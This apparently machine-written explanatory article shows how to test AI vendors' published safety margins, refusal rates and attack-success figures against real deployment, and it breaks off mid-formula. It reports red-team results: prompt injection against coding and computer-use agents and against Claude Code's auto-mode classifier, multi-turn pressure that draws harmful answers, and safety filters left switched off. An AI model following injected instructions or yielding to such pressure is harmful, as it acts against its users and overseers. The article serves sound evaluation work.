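# Checking the claimed safety margins of AI systems against their performance in deployment

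## What a safety margin is and what vendors publish

In engineering, a safety margin is the difference between the load a structure can bear and the load it carries. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term means the distance between a system's performance and the point at which that performance becomes unacceptable. Companies that sell AI systems publish figures that imply such a margin, such as the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses, the share of attacks that get past a filter, the error rate of a program that reads X-rays, and the score on a standard test.

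Each of these figures describes performance on a test, but a hospital or bank that buys the system needs to know how often it will go wrong with its own patients or customers, over months, while some users try to make it misbehave. Checking a claimed safety margin means finding out whether the margin implied by the published figure holds under those conditions.

### The engineer's ratio and difference

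*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes its definitions of safety factor and safety margin from mechanical engineering. A safety factor is the largest load that does not cause failure divided by the load engineers designed the system for. A safety margin is the difference between these loads.

If a hoist cable can hold up to 10 tonnes and its manufacturer rates it for 2, its safety factor is 10 / 2 = 5 and its safety margin is 10 - 2 = 8 tonnes. The manufacturer leaves this margin because the steel may have a flaw or a crew may misjudge the load. If rust weakens the cable until it holds only 6 tonnes and a crew lifts 3 tonnes with it, the factor falls to 2 and the margin to 3 tonnes. The lift still succeeds, so nobody on site learns that the margin has shrunk unless somebody tests the cable and weighs the load.

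Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as the reduction of risk and epistemic uncertainty where the possible outcomes are bad enough to count as harm. With risk, an engineer knows the probabilities and can calculate the expected harm, whereas with epistemic uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. An average error rate deals only with risk. One way to deal with uncertainty is a reserve, which they define mathematically. If θ is whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) is the expected harm from model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the lowest expected harm that any model could achieve if the designer knew θ. A cautious designer picks the model with the smallest worst-case value of either R(h, θ) / R*(θ), which corresponds to the safety factor, or R(h, θ) − R*(θ), which corresponds to the safety margin. *Engineering Safety in Machine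 Learning* (Varshney, 2016) adds the practical reason for looking at the worst case, which is that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more to them than its average.

### Margins in failure rates

An AI system bears no physical load, so someone must choose two other quantities to replace the two loads in the safety factor. For everyday harms, the natural choices are the failure rate and the tolerable rate. The failure rate is the share of uses in which a defined harmful or wrong outcome occurs. The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate that the deployer (the organisation putting the system to use) or a regulator accepts. The safety factor is the tolerable rate divided by the failure rate.

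Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer questions about doses and will accept one wrong dose in 1,000 answers. The vendor publishes a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so the safety factor is 10. Over a million answers, the chain would tolerate 1,000 wrong doses and expects 100. After release, the field rate, meaning the failure rate in deployment, is 1 in 500. The million answers contain 2,000 wrong doses, the factor is 0.5, and the margin is gone. The vendor may still have reported its test honestly, since customers asked harder questions than the testers did.

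A factor of 10 means the field rate can be up to ten times worse than the published figure before the chain exceeds its own limit. In the example, it was twenty times worse. A buyer who suspects a gap that large can derate the system, which means planning with a worse figure until someone has confirmed the published one for the conditions of use.

A safety margin is a ratio between the vendor's figure and an acceptable threshold, and the threshold is often harder to get. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, write that engineers in mature fields can sometimes look up the threshold in a technical standard that the legislator has approved. They see no such shortcut for general-purpose AI (models that perform a broad range of tasks), because the decision combines technical judgment with a moral judgment about what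 society accepts. Societies are also inconsistent about what they accept. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast the hundreds of thousands of deaths a year that people tolerate from motor vehicles with the tens of deaths in commercial aviation.

An average failure rate can also be acceptable when the rate for some groups is not. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore propose a further safety factor for fairness, which caps a protected group's risk of harm at, for instance, 5/4 of everyone else's. A deployer who wants that protection needs failure rates for each group, not just a single published average.

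### Margins in capability

For harms as severe as a mass-casualty weapon or the collapse of a power grid, developers cannot wait to observe a failure rate. They instead measure what a model can do and compare that with a level of capability they regard as dangerous. The safety margin is the gap between the two.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, contains a threshold precise enough to calculate a safety margin. A model reaches the cyberattack tier when it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If a model can do that only for challenges of up to two hours, the safety factor is 4 and the margin is six hours, which two doublings of capability would eliminate.

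Google DeepMind's safety margin relies on early warning. Its framework names "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without countermeasures. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* provided for early warning evaluations with an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of tests. The February 2025 version described an alert threshold that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next round, and allowed the threshold to be moved if progress outpaced the buffer. Google DeepMind (2025) says the company also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

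Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of what developers report, includes a model that had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by the third-party site ConductAtlas, reports the same result for that model and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports that cyber capability increased from one to the other. If the critical level stayed the same, the safety margin shrank while the published classification did not change, so the classification alone does not show how much margin is left.

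How large a safety margin should be is a matter of judgment. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley suggest setting thresholds well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway to it. They urge this most strongly for models whose developers intend to release the weights (the trained parameters), since a developer cannot recall those after release. Their other proposals concern measurement. Testers often estimate "uplift", which is how much more people achieve with the model's help than with, say, an internet search. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 25 percentage points, and a study finds an average of 15 points with a confidence interval from 5 to 30. Because the interval extends above the threshold, Raman and colleagues would want a larger study before anyone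 concludes that the model is below it.

Both kinds of margin can look larger than they are. Tests underestimate the failure rate when their cases are easier than real ones, and they underestimate capability when the testers fail to draw out what the model can do (under-elicitation). A skilled attacker with better tools may later get the same model to do more.

### What the European Code of Practice requires

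In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have a written text on safety margins, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Published in July 2025, it gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with their legal duties under the AI Act. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing those duties with fines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers "systemic risks", meaning harms on the scale of a whole society, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

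Measure 4.1 of the Code covers safety margins. A company that signs the Code must first define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on model capabilities, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. The company must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and build a safety margin into that decision. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

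The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the sources of the risk. For example, a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. The second is about the assessment, because testers may have failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past. The third is about the safeguards, which people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

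Measure 4.1 contains no number and no method for arriving at one. This is partly defensible, since no single ratio would make sense for both bioweapons and mass manipulation, and a premature figure could give false comfort. But it also means that two companies can both comply with margins of very different sizes. The paragraph on margins in METR's template closely follows the Code's wording, and a developer could adopt it whole without committing to any particular distance from a tier. The mention of past accuracy is the most promising basis for a number. For example, a company that found its earlier evaluations had understated capability by a third could size its next margin accordingly.

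Under Measure 7.2, each company must report details of its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are the most useful part for checking the claim later, because they can be compared with events. The published frameworks are less exact. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, developers have issued fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approach, but these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A margin cannot be measured without a quantitative threshold. The Code also doesn't help the pharmacy chain, which must still set its own tolerable rate of wrong doses because they are not a systemic risk.

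### What vendors publish, and how they get the numbers

Most safety figures for large models appear in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as giving essential information on limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, and warns that Google may update them as it revises a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on malicious use, loss of control, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as biology and hacking. Some companies cover severe risks in a separate document, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The frameworks that set the thresholds for these risks are also separate documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

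To measure accuracy or an error rate, a vendor runs the system on a set of cases for which people have already recorded the right answer, and counts the mistakes. Varshney and Alemzadeh write the average penalty over such a set as (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where m is the number of cases, h(xᵢ) is the system's answer to case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is the penalty for the difference. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate. A misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose then count the same, unless someone has given them different penalties.

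Benchmark scores are produced in much the same way, except that many vendors use the same questions, so buyers can compare models. Raman and colleagues regard benchmarks as quick and cheap but less accurate than red-teaming, in which experts probe a model interactively and at length. They recommend benchmarks as a first screen and red-teaming for any model whose score indicates a high potential for misuse. METR warns more bluntly in its template that no clear mapping exists from benchmark scores to a capacity for real-world harm. That weakens any capability margin stated in benchmark points, because nobody has established how much danger a score at the threshold represents.

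To measure a refusal rate, testers send the model a set of harmful requests and count how many it declines. To measure an attack success rate, they try to defeat a safeguard (any measure that prevents or limits harmful output) and divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. A person or another AI model judges what counts as a refusal or a success, so both rates depend on that judgment as well as on the requests or attacks the testers chose.

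Vendors of filters and diagnostic tools often report different measures, taken from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of harmful (or diseased) cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

Of these measures, only sensitivity and specificity describe the filter alone. Positive predictive value and failure rate also depend on how many of the messages are harmful. Suppose a filter has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and the vendor tests it on 10,000 messages, half of them harmful. It flags 4,500 harmful messages and 250 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value is about 95 per cent. In deployment, only 1 message in 100 is harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, the filter now flags 90 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, and its positive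 predictive value falls to about 15 per cent. It also misses 10 harmful messages, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the share of harmful messages doubles to 2 in 100, the filter misses 20 and the failure rate rises to 1 in 500, although the filter has not changed. A deployer can therefore learn little about the safety margin from a published sensitivity without knowing how many harmful messages to expect.

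### Why an AI system has no rated load

A hoist cable's manufacturer can print "2 tonnes" on a plate because the load is a single quantity that a crew can weigh before lifting. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a statement of its operating conditions: the users, inputs, tools, settings and volume of use under which a figure is meant to hold. This statement is useful, but much less precise than a weight.

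Part of the trouble is that people can type anything into a chatbot, and a test set can cover only a small fraction of it. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a similar problem in the training data, the examples from which a system learns. Those examples may come from a different population than the one the system is used on, and it may be impossible to find out which one. Or they may come from the right population but include almost no rare cases, so the system's behaviour in those cases depends on assumptions built into the model. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data will tend to have the same gaps. Samwald and colleagues also tell developers to consider the other software around a model and the computing power available while it runs, since both can alter its effects and the strength of its safeguards.

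Adversaries are a harder problem than physical wear such as rust, because they adapt. A person trying to jailbreak a model (to talk it out of its restrictions) tries one approach after another and shares what works. Raman and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that virtually all guardrails of the time were inadequate or unreliable, and advised ignoring them when setting some thresholds. METR's template, from August of the same year, sets a demanding bar for models with dangerous biological knowledge. Thousands of hours of red-teaming should fail to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for all kinds of requests. A safeguard that passes has something like a rated load, expressed in hours of attack, but the rating holds only until somebody invents a better attack.

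The software also changes after release, so a figure may describe a version that the vendor no longer serves.

Published figures are least dependable in the applications where an error does the most harm. Varshney separates low-stakes, high-volume applications, such as choosing which news story to show on a web page, from consequential decisions such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In the first group, a company can test on millions of real clicks, so its measured error rate will be close to the rate in use. In the second, the system often makes only a few predictions, and nobody can be sure that the training cases resemble the people it will be used on.

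## Turning a published figure into a testable claim

Before anyone can test a published figure, they have to restate it so that a test could prove it wrong. "Our chatbot is 99 per cent safe" does not meet this requirement, because two teams could run different tests, get different results and both be right. The tester needs to settle eight items first:

1. The event that counts as a failure. "A wrong dose" could mean any error, or only one large enough to injure somebody.
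2. The denominator, meaning what the failures are a share of: prompts, conversations, users, hours of operation or miles driven.
3. The operating conditions, down to details such as the languages people write in.
4. The exact configuration. This covers the snapshot (one fixed version of a model, which does not change after the vendor names it), its settings, its standing instructions and every active safeguard.
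5. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, and the rules it applies. Graders make mistakes, so their error rate belongs here too.
6. The effort allowed to an adversary, in attempts, hours or money. For a claim about ordinary use, the answer may be none.
7. The uncertainty, meaning the range of failure rates that fit the results. It shrinks as the number of trials grows.
8. The tolerable rate, which the safety margin depends on.

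A complete claim for the pharmacy chain's chatbot might cover questions about doses, typed in English on the chain's website by customers who aren't trying to trick it. The March snapshot answers them, with the chain's own instructions and the vendor's filter switched on. The claim is that no more than 1 answer in 1,000 contains a dose that two pharmacists both mark as wrong, and the test must establish this with 95 per cent confidence. If the chain adds Spanish or moves to the June snapshot, it has a new claim, which needs its own test even though the old result is some evidence for it.

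### A figure from a 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports an overall "harmless response rate" of 94.67 per cent (± 0.73) for harmful requests sent through the API, the interface that developers use to build the model into their own products. The failure rate is therefore 5.33 per cent, or about 1 harmful request in 19. The table fills in most of the list from the card's section on harmful requests.

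| Item | What Anthropic states | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A response that facilitates the harm requested | How serious each failure was |
| Denominator | Single prompts that are harmful or clearly violate the usage policy | The number of prompts, and how many times each one ran |
| Operating conditions | 16 policy areas and seven languages | The share of prompts from each area and language |
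| Configuration | Final snapshot, no system prompt, "thinking" enabled, extra production safeguards off | Other settings, such as how much randomness the responses contain |
| Grader | "Deliberately conservative" grading | Whether people or a model did the grading, and how often they were wrong |
| Adversary's effort | One prompt with no follow-up | Whether any prompts used known jailbreak techniques |
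| Uncertainty | ± 0.73 percentage points | Whether this is a 95 per cent interval or something narrower |
| Tolerable rate | None | The failure rate that would have delayed the release |

For the method, Anthropic refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and calls the two largely similar.

Some of these gaps could change what a deployer concludes. An overall rate is a weighted average, and without the weights nobody can recalculate it for a different mix of requests. The mix matters here because Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the difference to prompts about illegal substances. A service that answers questions about drugs would probably have a failure rate above 5.33 per cent on harmful requests, by Anthropic's definition of failure.

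The failure rate might be lower under the service's own definition of failure. Anthropic describes a response in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they contained procedural detail. A charity that works with drug users might count the same answers as successes, so it would need to regrade the responses, or a sample of them, before using the figure.

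The interval for Fable 5.1 is also oddly wide, more than four times as wide as the ± 0.16 that Anthropic gives for Opus 5 on the same test. Fewer responses or a different calculation would explain this, but Anthropic gives no reason in that section.

Figures with similar labels can also come from different tests, so comparisons within one card are much safer than comparisons between cards. In 2025, Anthropic reported an overall harmless response rate of 98.76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. That test was in English only, and Anthropic has since updated its evaluations, so the figure can't be compared directly with the one for Fable 5.1. Doing so would suggest that the failure rate has more than quadrupled. The newer card gives results for several recent models side by side, and notes that they differ from those in earlier cards because of such updates.

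### How the denominator changes the meaning

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1 per cent of messages. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate per message. That chance is about 2 per cent for a conversation in which the chatbot answers 20 messages (1 − 0.999²⁰), and more than 99 per cent for a user who has one such conversation on each of 250 working days. So a vendor who advertises one failure in a thousand messages and a critic who says almost every regular user will meet a failure within a year can both be right.

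Real failures are rarely independent. If a chatbot that has made one mistake tends to repeat it, the same number of failures is spread over fewer conversations. In the extreme case, where all 20 answers in a conversation fail together, only 0.1 per cent of conversations contain a failure. So with an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent per message, anywhere from 0.1 to 2 per cent of 20-message conversations could contain a failure, and a deployer who knows only the average should plan for 2 per cent.

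A failure rate measured on single prompts may be too low for the messages in a long conversation. In Anthropic's child-safety tests of Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90 per cent of single harmful requests on the API, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. When another AI model played a user who pursued a harmful aim over several messages, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 84 per cent of conversations (± 6). At 0.1 per cent per message, a conversation would need at least 160 messages to reach a 16 per cent failure rate. The gap is probably there because gradual pressure works better than a blunt request, though the conversations were also graded under their own rules. A deployer whose users hold long conversations needs to test conversations, because their failure rate can't be calculated from single-prompt results.

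The 5.33 per cent failure rate applies only to harmful prompts. The failure rate across all messages also depends on how many of them are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 messages were harmful, the model would give about 53 harmful responses per million messages.

An attack's success rate can be measured per attempt or per series of attempts. VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, targeting Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred, so some of the targets probably resist the attacker however often it tries. A buyer who saw only the 4.7 per cent figure would still badly underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

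An average across tasks can hide large differences, as an average across attempts can. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that an attacker has a 7.1 per cent chance overall of getting Claude Haiku 5.5 to follow hidden instructions within 15 attempts. The chance is 0.2 per cent for coding and 24.4 per cent for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. The 24.4 per cent figure is the relevant one for a company that wants the model to operate its desktop software.

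### Before and after safeguards

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, Fable 5.1 has a higher harmless response rate of 99.53 per cent (± 0.08). The failure rate there is 0.47 per cent, about an eleventh of the 5.33 per cent on the API. Anthropic attributes the difference to the website's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. A developer who builds on the API and writes no safety instructions should therefore plan for a failure rate of 5.33 per cent.

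*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. Testing before safeguards measures what the model could do for someone who gets round them by jailbreaking it, retraining it or stealing its weights, while testing afterwards measures how often the product helps with a dangerous request. A model can do well on the later test because it refuses or because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous. If it did well because it lacked the knowledge, the result offers little reassurance about a more capable successor.

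Bowen and colleagues compared developers' reports and found that most gave results from before or after safeguards were applied, but not both. OpenAI published both for its model o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not report results after safeguards, and Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba reported basic tests after safeguards for Qwen-2.5. Meta wrote one sentence for Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

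Bowen and colleagues also tested four models for both knowledge and compliance. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with weapons-related chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so the knowledge scores alone would have suggested that they were equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 per cent, but they knew less (55 and 45 per cent), so a jailbreak would have given an attacker less help. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the thresholds they used to sort the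 models, 60 per cent accuracy and 20 per cent compliance, were arbitrary.

Anthropic's reporting has changed since then. Its September 2026 card covers two configurations of one model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and represents the model's underlying capabilities, while Fable 5.1 is the version on general sale. Anthropic tested the model's hacking capabilities and had outside testers attack Fable 5.1 with its cyber safeguards running, so for hacking the card covers both the underlying capabilities and the safeguarded product. The harmless response rates are harder to classify, because the tested model had learned to refuse but lacked the real-time probes and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. The same is true of most of the agent tests for Haiku 5.5 on the Transparency Hub, including one in which the model refused 84.3 per cent of harmful coding requests.

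"Before" and "after" have therefore become too coarse for Anthropic's models, which exist in four configurations: a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, the released model on the bare API, the model with a system prompt, and the full product with filters and monitoring. Anyone stating a claim has to specify which of these it covers.

In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn from real use and from human red-teaming. These are good sources for a test, but the statement only ranks the two models. It doesn't give a failure rate, which a deployer would need to calculate a safety margin. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability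 across settings.

A figure measured with safeguards in place also holds only where those safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. The filters' test results, however accurate, did not apply to conversations on those platforms.

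### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Even a complete claim can be about the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, then used keywords, an AI model and finally human reviewers to narrow them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded these papers using a common questionnaire.

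About 22 per cent of the papers did not define what their benchmark measured. In the others, 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

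Two reviewers who coded the same paper for the review agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review's sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many of the tests behind system cards. Most of the benchmarks in the sample were not about safety. Alignment accounted for 8.1 per cent of them, although Quinn described them as safety benchmarks in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*. The review is still relevant to safety claims because the concepts in those claims are among the hardest to define.

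Anyone with results from several benchmarks can partly check whether the benchmarks measure what they claim to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should separate them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two "harmlessness" benchmarks rank the same ten models in very different orders, at least one is measuring something other than harmlessness.

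In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited a smaller group of eleven alignment benchmarks more closely, one of which tests AI graders rather than chatbots. Their rubric has eight dimensions, including whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests, keeps track of a conversation and helps users check its answers. Two outside coders scored every benchmark on each dimension as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured), and had to support any score above 0 with a quotation from the benchmark's paper. They agreed on 92 per cent of the scores, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.85.

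All eleven benchmarks scored 0 on helping users check answers, as did five more that the team added later. This matters for a safety margin because harm depends on what people do with a wrong answer. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1 answer in 500 and pharmacists catch nine out of ten of these errors, 1 customer in 5,000 gets the wrong dose. A model that presents its sources clearly might help pharmacists catch more errors, but none of these benchmarks would measure that improvement.

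The audit also found that a test built from real data can still be unrealistic. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations between users and chatbots, but it scores single responses. So even if a vendor's prompts come from real use, its test may not cover whole conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that a test of a model alone can't establish how a deployed system will behave. They describe two hospitals that use the same model. One passes questions straight to it, and the other makes it ask about medical history, medications and allergies first. The two systems respond differently to a question about a drug interaction, and no test of the model alone could predict both responses. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but had no detectable effect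 on GPT-4o.

Critics could fairly object that the rubric comes largely from research on how people use computers, so it was likely to find gaps in tests designed for other purposes. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different rubric would produce a different audit. Their narrower point holds without the rubric. The results for Fable 5.1 support it, because the model's failure rate is 5.33 per cent on the API but 0.47 per cent on claude.ai.

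### Claims that benchmarks can support

Benchmarks are an inexpensive way to compare models, and anyone can rerun them on each new version. Tests with real users are slower, and their results are hard to compare because each deployment differs. Vishwarupe and colleagues grant that benchmarks are therefore a useful and often necessary proxy.

A benchmark can support the claim that one model fails less often than another on a stated set of prompts in a stated configuration, provided the difference is larger than the uncertainty. It can also show that an update has made a model worse, and sometimes where. Anthropic, for example, used its test to trace most of Fable 5.1's decline relative to Opus 5 to one policy area. A benchmark can also support a claim about a narrow skill that it tests directly. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be generally valid for measuring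 performance on such problems, but they want more clarity before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning. They add that models have done markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

A benchmark score alone can't support a claim about the rate in deployment, because it leaves out the users, the surrounding software and the mix of requests. Even the ranking of two models may change between configurations. On the bare API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses more often than Opus 5 (5.33 against 3.66 per cent), but on claude.ai it gave them less often (0.47 against 1.46 per cent). A buyer using this test to choose between the two models would need to know which configuration its own product resembles.

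## How many trials a claimed failure rate needs

The pharmacy chain wants 95 per cent confidence that its chatbot gives a wrong dose in no more than 1 answer in 1,000. If the chain tests 100 answers and finds no errors, it learns very little, because a chatbot that gives a wrong dose in 1 answer in 100, ten times the allowed rate, would still pass that test 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### What a test without failures can establish

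If a chatbot fails with probability p on each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. At 95 per cent confidence, it is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

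If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials needed | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 3,000 |
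| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 |

The chain therefore needs 2,995 answers without a wrong dose. It would need ten times as many to confirm the vendor's published figure of 1 in 10,000.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n. The chain could allow for one failure by testing about 4,740 answers, but it has to decide this in advance. Testers who keep adding trials until the bound looks good enough will pass bad systems more than 5 per cent of the time.

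Allowing one failure is often worthwhile, because the smallest test, which allows none, rejects many good systems. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 2,995 answers and being rejected. With 4,740 answers and one error allowed, the chance of rejection falls to about 8 per cent.

### Seventy-two scenarios or 720 trials

The formula assumes independent trials, but many tests run the same prompt several times. A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much this matters. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that labels actions safe or risky) reviews each action so the user doesn't have to approve it. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

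Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several subscription plans in August 2026, after commissioning a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and kept the scenarios from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

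If the 720 runs are independent, the upper bound for each model is 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or about 0.42 per cent. But if all ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, they count as one trial. That leaves 72 trials and an upper bound of about 4 per cent.

Most tests fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent trials, and the bound is 2.3 per cent.

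Nobody can estimate ρ from results that are all zero. But in the same test, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. ρ is high if those successes came from only five scenarios and low if they came from 42 different ones. Anthropic doesn't give that breakdown, so a cautious buyer should use the 4 per cent bound. Even that may be too low if several of the 72 scenarios rely on the same trick.

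The ten runs per scenario were still useful. An attack that works one time in five has only an 11 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so repetition would probably have exposed it. But repetition can't provide information about scenarios that nobody wrote.

The result is also weak evidence about how much auto mode contributed. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time. Most of the protection in this test probably came from the models themselves, and the attacks may have been less effective because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

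### Attacks unlike those in the test

On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Later that month, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher reported attack success rates of 60 to 80 per cent against Opus 5 in auto mode, with only five runs per test.

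The disagreement is too large to be explained by small samples. Even three successes in five independent runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the attack works at least 19 per cent of the time, which is far above either bound. Both results can still be correct, because a confidence bound applies only to the population from which the trials were randomly sampled, in this case attacks of the kind that Trajectory Labs wrote. More runs tighten the bound for those attacks but don't extend it to other kinds.

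Suppose 2 per cent of the attacks a company faces are of a new kind that works 60 per cent of the time. The company's failure rate is then at least 1.2 per cent, almost three times the 0.42 per cent bound, even if every other attack fails.

Anthropic's results for auto mode vary with the sample. Auto mode missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who missed 86 per cent. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, auto mode missed 7 per cent of the synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic cautions against treating the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic.

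### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These calculations all assume that the grader has counted the failures correctly. If s is the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures that it flags) and f is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake, then the observed rate q is related to the true failure rate p by:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

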